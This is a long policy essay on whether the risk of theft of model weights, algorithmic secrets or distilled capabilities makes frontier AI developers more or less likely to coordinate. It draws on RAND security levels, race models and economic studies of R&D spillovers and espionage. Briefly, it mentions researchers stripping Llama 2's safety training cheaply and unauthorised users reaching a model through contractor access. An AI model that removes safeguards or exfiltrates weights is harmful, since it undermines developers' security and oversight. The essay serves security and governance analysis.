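# Does vulnerability to theft push AI developers toward coordination?

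## The argument and what can be stolen from an AI developer

A frontier AI model, meaning one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time, costs far more to make than to copy. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Yet the finished product is a computer file, and a rival who obtains the file, or the methods behind it, avoids most of the expense. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete to build each next model, and the governments of the United States and China follow this competition for military as well as economic reasons. Writers on AI policy disagree about whether a developer has more or less reason to coordinate with its rivals when they can steal from it.

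### The dispute

Some people argue that vulnerability to theft makes AI developers more likely to coordinate. Developers race, which here means giving up safety or caution for speed, because being first is valuable. If rivals can copy each advance within weeks, being first is much less valuable, and moving faster won't shut them out. A developer that can't prevent theft therefore has to bargain with others if it wants to influence what they do with powerful AI. A secure leader, meaning the most advanced developer or state when nobody can steal its advances, can keep what it invents and act without bargaining. On this view, better security could make the world more dangerous by removing the strongest player's reason to negotiate.

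Those who think vulnerability to theft makes coordination less likely argue that it threatens the leading developer's lead, meaning the time a rival would need to match its present capability. A company six months ahead can spend three months on testing and remain ahead, but not if a rival has already stolen its model. Theft also gives the model to someone else, who may be less responsible. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the nonprofit Palisade Research, argued in a 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, that an actor under enough pressure to steal a model is unlikely to follow its owner's safety plans. Theft also weakens agreements not to build a system, because a party to the agreement could steal the system instead, or copies may have already reached people who never agreed to anything.

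Both arguments can be partly right, since theft may both reduce the benefit of winning and leave developers less time for caution. Which effect is larger depends a good deal on what is stolen.

### What leaks

The most complete theft is of the model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up a finished model. According to RAND, a thief who has them needs only chips to run the model and its architecture, the arrangement of its parts, which the thief may be able to work out from the file itself. RAND put the cost of running GPT-4-class models in 2024 at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). The owner's safeguards then offer little protection. Ladish's group stripped the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars. A thief with few chips can run only a few copies, which limits the benefit. Skilled staff help a little if the thief only wants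 to use the model, and far more if the thief wants to build its successor.

Algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods for training or running models, can also be stolen. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, report that between 2012 and 2023 the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. At that rate, a rival whose methods were a year behind would need nearly three times the computing power for the same result, and a leak could remove that disadvantage. This is a rough upper bound on what a thief could gain, since researchers published many of those improvements. The thief would also still need training chips, data and people skilled enough to turn a stolen method into a working model.

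The remaining route is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. It transfers capability without a break-in or access to the weights, and requires only an account, a large number of queries and chips for training. Miles Brundage wrote in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, an essay from early 2025, that people sometimes overstate what distillation achieves. Even if the Chinese company DeepSeek had partly distilled its R1 model from OpenAI's o1, which he had not seen anyone show conclusively, R1 still trailed OpenAI's best models on various benchmarks. He also thought distillation was hard to stop without making the product less useful, since customers have to receive the same outputs that a copier would train on.

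Leakage covers any unwanted transfer of an advance to a rival, whether through weights, secrets or unauthorised distillation. Each needs its own defence, mainly because they differ in size. A model with a trillion weights takes up a few terabytes. If a data centre limits outgoing data to one megabyte per second, two terabytes would take about 23 days of continuous transfer, long enough for someone to notice. A page of notes on a training method would take a few thousandths of a second, or an engineer could leave with the method memorised.

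Brundage, a policy researcher formerly at OpenAI, used this difference to argue for partial security. Almost nobody needs to read the weights directly, including most researchers at the company that owns them. They only need to send the model questions and receive answers. So a company could keep the weights in a secure system that allows only narrow, closely monitored access. He pointed to the master keys behind secure internet traffic, which their owners routinely protect from theft even though the keys serve billions of people. He mostly gave up on algorithmic secrets because he thought they were too costly to protect in bulk. He considered the loss bearable because the secrets are valuable only to someone with the computing hardware to use them, and hardware is easier to control.

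Specialists disagree about whether Brundage's vault would work. Some experts interviewed by RAND thought limits on outgoing data were an extremely useful defence that placed little burden on legitimate users, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to normal work. Even if Brundage is right, a developer that protects its weights but leaks its ideas is only partly secure. A rival could not copy the model immediately, but could train an equivalent once it had enough chips. The developer's lead would last about as long as the rival needed to get those chips and finish training, which may not be long if the rival already has plenty of chips. The claim that a secure leader can ignore everyone else therefore applies only partly to a developer with such a vault.

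### How well developers guard it

Most discussion of the subject uses RAND's five security levels for model weights. Each level describes the strongest attackers a system could be expected to stop, and RAND lists protective measures for each level.

| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Examples of what RAND's benchmark requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
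| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, never on staff devices |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled insiders | Access to weights only through copy-resistant software; two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Standard operations by the leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data; four layers |
| SL5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | Weights on a fully isolated network except in production use; eight layers |

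RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Its experts agreed about the lowest security levels but disagreed about the highest. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state that had made the theft a priority.

The scale covers only model weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drew up a similar scale for algorithmic secrets, and a company could reasonably be at level 4 on one and level 2 on the other. Their main remedy is compartmentalisation, which limits how many people know all the secrets and how many machines store them all. At the upper levels, this means vetting staff to government standards and restricting researchers' travel and communication. These restrictions slow research, which is a large part of why algorithmic secrets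 are harder to protect than weights.

Ladish guessed in February 2024 that most leading developers were between SL2 and SL3. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), who co-leads a task force working on SL5, estimated that most were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. She added that weights still sometimes sat on researchers' laptops, a practice that should end at SL2 under RAND's benchmark. A 2026 assessment, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, places frontier companies broadly at SL3. If these guesses are comparable, the industry has climbed perhaps half a level in two years and is still at a level that does not stop state attackers.

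The companies' own documents are consistent with this picture but do not prove it. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) described measures to keep outsiders from obtaining its weights (Anthropic's safety levels are its own scale, not RAND's). The policy behind those measures did not commit the company to stopping state programmes aimed specifically at it. Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 goes further. *Closing the AI Security Gap* highlights two of the report's controls. One allows only approved software to run, which is an SL4 measure. The other limits outgoing data, but in the network and not yet in the hardware, as SL4 requires. The public version of Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sensibly leaves out details that might help an attacker, but this also means outsiders cannot check much.

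Independent reviewers are more critical. IAPS's *After Mythos*, a 2026 policy paper named for Anthropic's Mythos model, describes most frontier companies as open to exploitation by highly capable criminals as well as states. If that is right, some of them fall short of SL3. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that company safety frameworks sometimes lack genuinely independent audits. SL3 is therefore best read as an informed guess that may be too high. It is much more certain that the companies are exposed to a determined major state.

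Even so, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a thief breaking into a closed developer and copying a frontier model's weights. The closest cases are leaks. RAND counted one certain and one arguable case of a permanent leak of a model that was leading at the time, citing a Meta model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. The other known lapses involved information or access rather than weights. A hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and took information about its technology. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recounts that episode and another in April 2026, when unauthorised users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview through access meant for a contractor. It describes them using the model, not copying it. Thiergart recalled that a Google engineer left with more than 500 documents about chip design.

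A clean public record is weak evidence that nobody has stolen a model, because a theft by a competent intelligence service would probably stay secret. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state operations they knew of had never become public. Ladish said in 2024 that he expected state theft of weights or other crucial secrets had already happened, though he offered no proof.

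### Three meanings of "coordination"

The claim that theft pushes developers toward coordination sounds like one claim, but the word covers three outcomes with different causes.

Suppose two companies can each copy the other's work. One concludes that a new model will give it only a few weeks' advantage, so it cuts back a rushed training run and tests for longer. It is showing restraint without an agreement, since it has told its rival nothing and may reverse course next month. Such restraint requires only that being first has become less valuable, and that the company responds by slowing down rather than trying to gain more from those few weeks.

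An agreement between rivals is a set of mutual commitments to limit, slow, inspect or share AI development. For example, the two companies might promise each other to hold off on a certain kind of model and let inspectors check. If easy copying reduces what each company gains by getting ahead, both may be more willing to sign. But it doesn't help either one tell whether the other is keeping its word, and it may make the agreement harder to police.

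In joint defence, some developers or states cooperate to stop others from copying them. The two companies might, for example, pool what they know about hackers and close their systems to a third party. The Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* describes an industry body of this general kind, through which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI work together on safety and security. Theft leads quite directly to joint defence because strong security is expensive to attempt alone. Ladish guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget, which would put the first company to pay for it at a disadvantage against those that did not. Thiergart argued that SL5, unlike the lower levels, requires industry and government to act together.

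Joint defence also works against the other two. If it succeeds, its members stop leaking to outsiders and, as a group, come closer to being a secure leader, which on the first view has no need to negotiate. A pact against foreign copying is therefore poor evidence that theft makes rivals restrain themselves, and may instead be evidence of a race between blocs.

### When leakage is mutual

The argument that vulnerability leads to negotiation also requires the vulnerability to be mutual. Each side must have something worth stealing and be able to steal from the other. If only the leader is vulnerable, it has a reason to improve its security, while the follower benefits if the leader keeps making advances to steal. The follower therefore gains little by asking for a slowdown.

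The United States and China are plainly both able to steal from AI developers. RAND cites a press report that American agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011 alone, and a statement by the FBI's director implying that China employs more than 175,000 hackers. But for now China probably has more to gain from theft, even though a shortage of chips would limit what it could do with a stolen model. Brundage judged in early 2025 that American companies were further ahead of China's than some commentators appreciated, largely because they had more computing power. Thiergart noted that Chinese developers have published the weights of most of their models, so the United States can download those without stealing them. Unreleased models and unpublished methods are still worth taking. Vulnerability to theft would be closer to mutual if Chinese developers caught up and stopped publishing. In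 that situation, Thiergart worried that each side could sabotage the other's systems at a critical moment. Both sides could be vulnerable to sabotage even while theft is one-sided, but sabotage would destroy an advance rather than share it.

Two American companies come closer to meeting the condition, though not for weights, because a company that ran a competitor's stolen model would risk prosecution. Brundage judged that no company was more than a few months ahead of its nearest competitor in the main area of competition, so each has something the other wants. Knowledge does flow in both directions, because staff take secrets with them when they change employers and any company can query a rival's public product. If theft restrains American companies toward each other, it must do so through these slower leaks, and a company that copies this way must still train its own model. Theft by a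 foreign state gives the same companies a common adversary, which is a much stronger reason for joint defence than for a truce among themselves.

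## How theft changes the value of winning a race

The claim that theft restrains developers depends on how much better it is to win a race than to lose it. Theft makes winning less valuable and losing less bad, because the loser doesn't stay behind for long. Better security makes winning more valuable for the country that has it, and losing worse for its rivals, who can no longer catch up by copying its work. Either change gives one side a stronger reason to race. People who make this argument usually present it as a possible drawback of security, not as proof that security does more harm than good.

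Peter Jordan's forum post *Hot Take* compares two extremes. If anyone could steal any model, training one would bring no profit or military advantage, so hardly anyone would pay for it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people at all intellectual work, would arrive only if a wealthy group funded it as philanthropy. If theft were impossible, the first company or country to reach AGI could dominate everyone else, so the incentive to race would be huge. Jordan places the real world between these extremes, since states could almost certainly steal from the leading developers but most private individuals could not. He infers that each improvement in security makes racing more attractive, because fewer outsiders can steal the winner's product and compete with it.

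Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, made a similar point there in reply to tlevin, a contributor who wanted developers to protect their most powerful models from theft. Habryka thought that a lack of moats (barriers that stop competitors from copying a success) strongly discourages people from developing a technology, so a country that expects its opponents to catch up almost at once is less tempted to sprint towards AGI. He was unsure whether security makes racing better or worse overall, and he thought this deterrent mattered less than the chance theft gives each side to check what the other has.

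People can accept all of this and still want more security. Leopold Aschenbrenner, in *Lock Down the Labs*, complained that American developers were practically handing the key secrets of AGI to the Chinese Communist Party, and called for an immense effort to protect those secrets. He too thinks theft would shrink an American lead, but he wants to keep that lead because he expects very advanced AI to bring a decisive military advantage and doesn't want China to have it. His disagreement with Jordan is mostly about whether a large American lead would be good.

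### An illustration in numbers

Some invented numbers make the argument easier to test. Suppose that sole possession of the best model is worth *d* points a month to its owner. The rival builds an equivalent model at a monthly rate *m* and steals the original at a monthly rate *k*. Either event ends the advantage, so the rates add up and the advantage lasts 1/(*m* + *k*) months on average. The gain from winning rather than losing is therefore:

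gain = *d* / (*m* + *k*)

Let *d* be 10 and *m* be 1/18, so a rival working independently needs 18 months on average. Without theft, *k* is 0 and winning is worth 180 points. If a theft takes three months on average, *k* is 1/3 and winning is worth about 26 points.

Suppose that racing raises a developer's chance of winning by 30 percentage points, and that its expense and added danger together amount to a loss of 20 points. Without theft, winning is worth 180 points, so racing gains the developer 30% of that, or 54 points, which is well above the loss. With a theft every three months, racing gains only about 8 points, so the developer does better at a slower pace.

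| Average time until a theft | Average sole possession | Gain from winning | What racing brings in | Worth a cost of 20? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No theft | 18 months | 180 | 54 | Yes |
| 12 months | 7.2 months | 72 | 22 | Just |
| 6 months | 4.5 months | 45 | 14 | No |
| 3 months | 2.6 months | 26 | 8 | No |

Jordan's inference about each improvement in security needs a qualification. Better security always makes winning more valuable, but a developer that goes from a theft every three months to one every six still has no reason to race. With these numbers, racing becomes worthwhile only when thefts are more than about ten and a half months apart. Moderate improvements to very poor security might therefore not change anyone's speed.

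The effect of theft also depends on how quickly rivals catch up without it. If they need only three months, winning is worth just 30 points even with perfect security, which is too little to justify racing. Brundage put the gap between leading American companies at no more than a few months, so theft may change little between them. The argument applies better to countries, if one of them would hold a long lead without theft.

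Nobody knows the real value of *k*, but restraint depends on the rate that developers expect. If a spy steals a model and nobody suspects it, the owner's lead shrinks but the owner is just as keen to win.

### How much the prize explains

The illustration takes for granted that developers race for the prize. Two formal models support this, although neither is about theft.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, modelled two players who each decide when to deploy AGI, knowing that a failure would ruin them both. Tan found that even a very large disaster doesn't deter them, because each player compares going first with going second, and the loss from the disaster is the same in both cases. Their decision therefore depends on the difference between the winner's prize and the loser's. If that difference is large, both players rush to deploy even when the expected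 result is a loss.

Tan's remedies include sharing the prize, for example through windfall clauses, which commit a winner in advance to give away part of its gains. Theft also leaves the loser with something, so it should weaken the rush in a similar way. But the loser's share from theft is uncertain, unlike the known share a windfall clause promises, and the winner will try to prevent the theft.

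In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) calculated how much of the racing comes from competing for the prize. In the model, three companies choose how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable during the period in which AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. When the companies race, this period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If they all followed a single rule that served their joint interest, the period would last 69 months and the chance would fall to about 4%.

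The companies in Gan's model go too fast because each wants to beat the others to the prize and because each bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. Removing only the contest closed more than 90% of the gap in risk. The share of the gap attributed to the contest depended on which cause Gan removed first, and it averaged 65% across the two orders. That average fell to 44% when Gan assumed a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed.

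These percentages are less informative than they look. Gan assumed that racing companies put half their computing power into research, then set the strength of the contest at whatever level would make them do so. The model's other motives provided less than a tenth of the incentive needed, so the contest had to provide the rest. This gives some reason to think that if companies race that hard, they do so because of the prize, but it isn't evidence that they race that hard.

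Gan also worked out what would happen if every company published its findings immediately. No company could get ahead, and because each company's research would advance everyone's models, each would bear all of the danger it added. The companies would then slow to the pace of the common rule without any agreement. This is the best theoretical support for the idea that leakage could replace an agreement, but theft is a poor substitute for universal publication. Gan noted that even real open releases fall short, because they come late, leave some research private and reach foreign rivals. Theft has the same defects, and often only one side gains from it.

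### Why developers might race anyway

Jordan noticed that investors' behavior seemed to contradict his own argument. If several governments would immediately steal any AGI, investors should refuse to pay for it, yet OpenAI had raised $40 billion in its latest funding round with the explicit goal of building AGI. He was equally puzzled that people invest in open-source models, which anyone can copy.

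Ordinary revenue probably explains much of this. A foreign intelligence service that steals a model doesn't take the owner's customers, who pay for a working service and most of whom would not buy one from a spy agency. Another participant in tlevin's thread described a company that builds a powerful model mainly for commercial reasons and isn't much discouraged by the possibility of theft. A developer that gives its weights away can also earn money from related services, so a model can be worth building even without sole possession of it.

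State theft therefore reduces the military and political value of winning much more than the commercial value. This makes the argument weaker for companies, which mostly depend on customers and investors, than for a government that funds AI to dominate its rivals. In the illustration, just 15 points of extra sales that no thief could take would make racing worthwhile again, even with a theft every three months.

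The formula values every month of sole possession equally, but a few months with the best model might be enough to gain an irreversible advantage before a theft. Suppose that three uninterrupted months bring a further 300 points. Even if thefts take three months on average, the winner has about a 31% chance of keeping sole possession that long, counting the risk that the rival catches up by itself. This adds 93 points to the value of winning, and racing then gains about 36 points and loses 20. The threat of theft could even make the leader hurry, since it would need to use its advantage before losing it.

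A thief with too few chips can't take the whole advantage either. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Toby Ord imagined that the computing power used to train models levels off at about the GPT-4 level, while the amount used to run them grows a hundredfold. Stolen weights would then save a thief only the cost of training a GPT-4-class model, which Ord noted was falling about fourfold a year. The thief would still have to pay the much larger cost of running the model to use it as widely as a leading company does. In the illustration, if theft removes only a fifth of the owner's monthly advantage, winning is still worth about 149 points and racing brings in about 45.

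A lack of chips matters less to a thief who needs only a few answers, such as instructions for a weapon. Jordan had set misuse aside to keep his post short, and he conceded that the case for better security is much stronger for anyone who worries mainly about misuse. He also suggested that in an obviously insecure world, companies might see that others would misuse a dangerous capability and decide not to create it. That would also be restraint, but it would come from fear of what a thief might do rather than from a smaller prize for winning the race.

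The leader can also spend money on security instead of slowing down. In the illustration, lengthening the average time until a theft from three months to twelve raises the value of winning from 26 points to 72. A developer with an even chance of winning should be willing to give up as many as 23 points for that, and racing would then be just about worthwhile as well. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to do this. Whether it works depends on how much protection money can buy against a top state, and RAND's experts disagreed about that.

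### Whether theft rules out a decisive lead

The prize for winning may stay large despite frequent theft if a decisive advantage is within reach. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argued that theft makes such an advantage less likely. They meant a lead large enough to allow complete world domination, and they doubted that any single step in AI capability would provide one. If AI improves gradually, the leader may need to be many steps ahead, for example at level 30 while its competitors are at level 15. Competitors are unlikely to fall that far behind if they can steal the leader's weights and are skilled enough to use and improve the model. They could also distil the model, sabotage the leader's work or attack its data centres.

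Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum did not consider this conclusive, because AI might help developers defend themselves against theft, and AI that quickly builds better AI could open a wide gap between the leader and its rivals. But they argued that such fast development would also make humans more likely to lose control altogether, in which case the leader would not have a decisive advantage either.

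They summarised their case as a game in which two actors each choose whether to race or hold back. They changed the payoffs as their argument went on, and warned readers to give little weight to anything about the numbers except their order.

| Outcome for one actor | The case for racing | Counting the dangers of a race | Doubting a decisive lead | Adding deterrence and cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
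| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Racing alone initially has a payoff of 4, so an actor does better by racing whatever the other one does. Doubts about a decisive lead reduce that payoff to 3, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concluded that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is correct in the strict sense, but the change is small. An actor that is certain its rival will hold back now gets 3 either way. If there is any chance that the rival will race, racing is still the better choice, because against a racing rival an actor gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Theft is only one of several reasons they gave for the lower payoff.

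Holding back becomes clearly attractive only when the payoff for mutual restraint rises from 3 to 5. If the numbers are taken literally, an actor should then hold back if it thinks its rival is less than two-thirds likely to race. But that increase comes from deterrence and cooperation, not from theft. Anyone who cites the final table as evidence that theft leads to cooperation is assuming much of the conclusion.

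The tables may understate the effect of theft because they keep the payoff for holding back alone at 0, even though losing should be less harmful when the loser can steal the winner's model. Suppose theft raises that payoff to 1.5 and lowers the payoff for racing alone to 2.5, while each actor still gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. Each then does better by holding back, whatever the other does. But if the payoff for racing alone is still 3.5, each prefers to race when the other holds back and to hold back when the other races. One then pays for development while the other waits and copies.

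### Restraint, free-riding and agreement

A smaller prize can therefore make both developers slow down, or it can lead one to free-ride on the other. A free-rider may look restrained because it spends little on the most advanced models, but it relies on someone else to keep building them. The benefit is also limited if the leader slows down while a rival stays in the race. In Gan's model, one company's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds every company, because the others slow down only partly.

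Neither kind of behaviour is an agreement, and a developer that has slowed down can speed up again as soon as winning becomes more valuable. In the illustration, this happens if the average time until a theft rises from six months to twelve. A new source of revenue or a belief that a decisive advantage is close could have the same effect. The rival would have no grounds for complaint and might not find out in time.

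A smaller prize may still make an agreement easier to accept, since each side gives up less by signing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that the United States and China would find it much harder to cooperate on safety research in a race where everyone places enormous value on being first. Tan also discusses a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Theft reduces that advantage, so it could help make restraint stable. But Tan points out that their model covers the choice players face before a race begins. In Tan's own model, the race is already under way, and each player expects the other to accelerate.

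The same change reduces what each side gains from an agreement. A promise not to race is valuable when the side making it would otherwise race. With a theft every three months, neither developer in the illustration would race, so neither has much reason to make concessions for the other's promise.

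## Whether companies cooperate when their research leaks

Economists have asked since the 1980s whether firms cooperate when their research leaks to rivals. They mostly studied manufacturers, and the leaks were usually legal, as when a competitor takes apart a new product and copies what it finds. In a well-known model, firms have a reason to cooperate when much of their research leaks. But they cooperate to do more research, so if AI companies behaved the same way, coordination would speed up AI progress.

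### Two firms, deciding separately or together

d’Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, imagined two firms that sell the same product. Each firm first chooses an amount of research, *x*, and then how much to produce. Research lowers the cost of making each unit, and a share β of every saving also reaches the rival for free. Firm 1's cost per unit is therefore *A* − *x*₁ − β*x*₂, where *A* is the cost before any research. The price is *a* − *bQ*, so it falls as total output *Q* rises. Research costs a firm γ*x*²/2, which means that doubling it quadruples the expense.

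The firms always compete for customers, but they can choose their research separately or choose the amounts that maximise their combined profit. Each firm's research is then:

separate research = (*a* − *A*)(2 − β) / [4.5*b*γ − (2 − β)(1 + β)]

joint research = (*a* − *A*)(1 + β) / [4.5*b*γ − (1 + β)(1 + β)]

The formulas are the same except that the second has (1 + β) where the first has (2 − β). A larger value there increases the numerator and reduces the denominator. Joint research therefore exceeds separate research when 1 + β is greater than 2 − β, or when β is above one half.

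A rival's research affects a firm in two ways. It makes the rival's product cheaper, which takes customers from the firm, but whatever leaks makes the firm's own product cheaper too. If less than half leaks, the loss of customers matters more, and each firm would like the other to do less research. If more than half leaks, each would like the other to do more. Firms that decide together how much research to do take these effects on each other into account.

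Suppose that *a* − *A* is 10, *b* is 1 and γ is 2, and that *A* is at least 5.6, so that research can't push costs below zero.

| Share that leaks (β) | Research per firm, chosen separately | Research per firm, chosen jointly | Profit per firm, separately | Profit per firm, jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 12.3 | 13.2 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 14.8 | 14.8 |
| 0.8 | 1.8 | 3.1 | 16.2 | 17.4 |

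Firms that decide separately do a third less research when 80% of it leaks than when 20% does, but their technology improves about as much. Each firm's cost per unit falls by about 3.2 in both cases, because the firm receives more of its rival's research when more leaks, which makes up for both firms doing less. Leakage can therefore reduce what developers spend on research without slowing progress. If the firms cooperate when 80% leaks, the cost per unit falls by 5.6.

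In the model, the firms want something like an agreement to slow down when little of their research leaks. At 20% leakage, both gain by cutting their research from 2.6 to 1.6. This counts against the hope that theft will lead rivals to agree on a slower pace. Each firm also has a reason to break the agreement. If one keeps to 1.6 while the other does 2.8, the profit of the firm that breaks the agreement rises to 14.2, and the other's falls to 11.3, which is less than it earned with no agreement.

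The incentive to cooperate shrinks to zero as leakage (β) rises to one half, then grows again as the firms start to want more research from each other.

Much also depends on whether partners only share their findings or also set their research budgets jointly. d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990), in an erratum to their article, pointed out that members of a research agreement leak more to each other than firms outside one do, and that perfect sharing would make β equal to 1. In the example, two firms that share everything but set their own budgets do only 1.4 units of research each, and their costs fall by 2.9. If they also set their budgets jointly, they do 4 units each and their costs fall by 8 (this requires *A* to be at least 8). Kamien, Muller and Zang (1992), in *Research Joint Ventures and R&D Cartels*, found a similar contrast. A joint venture whose members still competed in research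 produced less technological improvement than independent firms did. AI companies that shared their findings but kept separate budgets might therefore slow down a little, whereas a single joint programme could go much faster.

All of this assumes that both firms leak equally. Atallah (2005), in *Research Joint Ventures Cartelization with Asymmetric R&D Spillovers*, let leakage differ between firms and found that a firm that leaks little prefers competition to a full joint venture if its rival leaks a lot. The firm already receives much of its rival's work, and in a joint venture it would have to share its own. This partly supports the idea that a secure leader prefers not to cooperate. Atallah's firms competed when the difference in leakage was moderate, but when it was large they coordinated their research budgets without sharing their results.

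### What European firms did

*R&D Cooperation and Spillovers* (Cassiman and Veugelers, 1999) tested whether leaks affect cooperation among 411 Belgian manufacturers that had introduced a new or improved product or process between 1990 and 1992. In a 1993 survey, managers rated from 1 to 5 how well secrecy, complexity and a head start protected their firm's innovations. They also rated how much the firm's own innovation depended on public information from patents, conferences, journals and trade fairs. Cassiman and Veugelers then looked at which firms took an active part in joint research projects (185 did).

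Firms that relied more on outside information were more likely to cooperate, as most theory predicts. But firms that protected their results well were also more likely to cooperate, contrary to most of the models. Cassiman and Veugelers thought poor protection encourages free-riding. A partner can absorb a firm's knowledge while hiding its own, and outsiders can benefit from the joint project without paying for it.

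The result for protection is less general than the result for outside information. For all kinds of partner combined, it was no longer statistically significant once Cassiman and Veugelers accounted for whether a firm did research permanently. It held up for cooperation with suppliers and customers, through whom secrets often reach competitors, but protection made no difference to cooperation with universities and research institutes. Causation could also run the other way, since a joint project may change how well a firm protects its results. But Cassiman and Veugelers found that working with suppliers or customers, if anything, weakened protection, which would make the connection they found harder to detect.

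Only 33 of the firms cooperated with a competitor, too few for a separate analysis. So the study doesn't show whether leaks lead competitors to cooperate with each other, which is the question that matters most for rival AI developers. It also relies on managers' opinions at a single time. The basic pattern does not seem to be limited to Belgium, though. *Understanding co-operative R&D activity*, by Abramovsky, Kremp and colleagues, examined firms in France, Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom, including service companies, and its results supported those of Cassiman and Veugelers.

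*An empirical evaluation of the determinants of Research Joint Venture Formation* (Hernan Gonzalez, Marín and Siotis, 2003) used a large database of European ventures and found that leakage made firms more likely to join one. In supplementary results, firms joined less often in industries where findings took longer to spread, and the effectiveness of patents made no clear difference. In an earlier version of the paper, leakage had an effect only in research-intensive industries, and ventures formed only where a few firms held a large enough share of the market. Frontier AI has both features, so this is the most favourable evidence for the idea that leakage leads AI companies to cooperate.

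The two sets of findings may be compatible. Cassiman and Veugelers compared how well individual firms kept their secrets, whereas Hernan Gonzalez and colleagues looked at how quickly knowledge spread through whole industries. A firm may gain more from cooperating when knowledge spreads quickly through its industry, and be more willing to cooperate when it can control what its partners take. An AI company with reasonable security might then make a better partner than one that leaks everything. But these studies counted joint research projects, not agreements to do less research, so they offer little evidence about whether leakage would lead rivals to slow down together.

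### What theft did for East Germany

Espionage is closer to the theft that worries AI developers. A surviving database from the Stasi, East Germany's Ministry for State Security, lists 189,725 pieces of information that it received from informants abroad between 1970 and 1989. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2017) used the keywords on each item to assign it to one or more of 16 industries. They then tested whether industries that received more stolen information caught up faster with their West German counterparts over the next three years in total factor productivity, which is output from a given amount of labour and capital.

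The Stasi might have sent its spies to industries that were about to catch up anyway, so Glitz and Meyersson also looked at what happened when productive informants stopped reporting. Those informants had probably often retired or lost their jobs. The estimated benefit of espionage was, if anything, larger. In the version published in 2020, they concluded that without espionage, East German productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War.

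A small number of high-quality items produced most of the benefit. Espionage helped most in industries already close to the West German level, presumably because their engineers could make better use of what the spies sent.

East Germany fell further behind West Germany in computers and electronics, where technology moved fastest, even though the sector was the Stasi's main target. According to the 2017 version of the study, West Germany's productivity advantage in the sector grew from 376% in 1972 to 416% in 1989. Glitz and Meyersson estimated that it would have reached 562% without espionage. In comments carried by OODA Loop, Meyersson called espionage a way to keep up, not a strategy for leading the world. The historian Kristie Macrakis said in the same piece that East Germany's copying ran into trouble when the country tried to make a one-megabyte memory chip.

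East Germany also did less research of its own, which is the free-riding described earlier. East German industries that received more stolen information went on to file fewer patents, while West German patenting did not change. According to the 2017 estimates, without espionage, extra East German research would have made up for about a quarter of the lost benefit.

However, patents are an imperfect measure of research, and engineers who adapt a stolen design may learn a lot without inventing anything they can patent. In *Inventor Mobility After the Fall of the Berlin Wall*, Hünermund and Hipp (2024) followed more than 25,000 East German inventors after 1990, when most of their employers closed or changed hands. Inventors in fields where spies had supplied Western knowledge were more likely to find a new employer and keep inventing. Theft may therefore have reduced East Germany's output of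 inventions without making its inventors less capable. A rival that relies on stolen AI methods could likewise keep a skilled workforce, ready to speed up its own research if the supply stopped.

West German firms may have carried on as before because the two economies were largely separate, so East German copies took few of their customers. Glitz and Meyersson noted that espionage might have reduced West Germany's productivity growth if the two countries had competed in the same market. AI companies compete internationally for some customers, so theft could affect their research more than it affected West German firms' research.

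### Applying this to AI developers

The two-firm model resembles the AI industry in that only a few companies build frontier AI. It describes a race less well, because research in the model lowers costs gradually and no firm gains a lasting advantage by finishing first. It is therefore a better guide to ordinary commercial competition between AI companies than to a contest between states for military superiority.

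Antitrust law is also more lenient towards some kinds of cooperation than others. d'Aspremont and Jacquemin described American and European rules as permissive towards rivals that share the costs and results of a research project. An agreement among AI companies to hold back their products or research would probably face more suspicion, because competition law exists largely to stop rivals from limiting competition together. Companies may therefore find it legally easier to cooperate on speeding up than on slowing down. Governments that negotiate with each other don't face this obstacle. Companies generally don't face it either when they share information about attempts to copy models, as some American AI companies do, but that is joint defence rather than an agreement to slow down.

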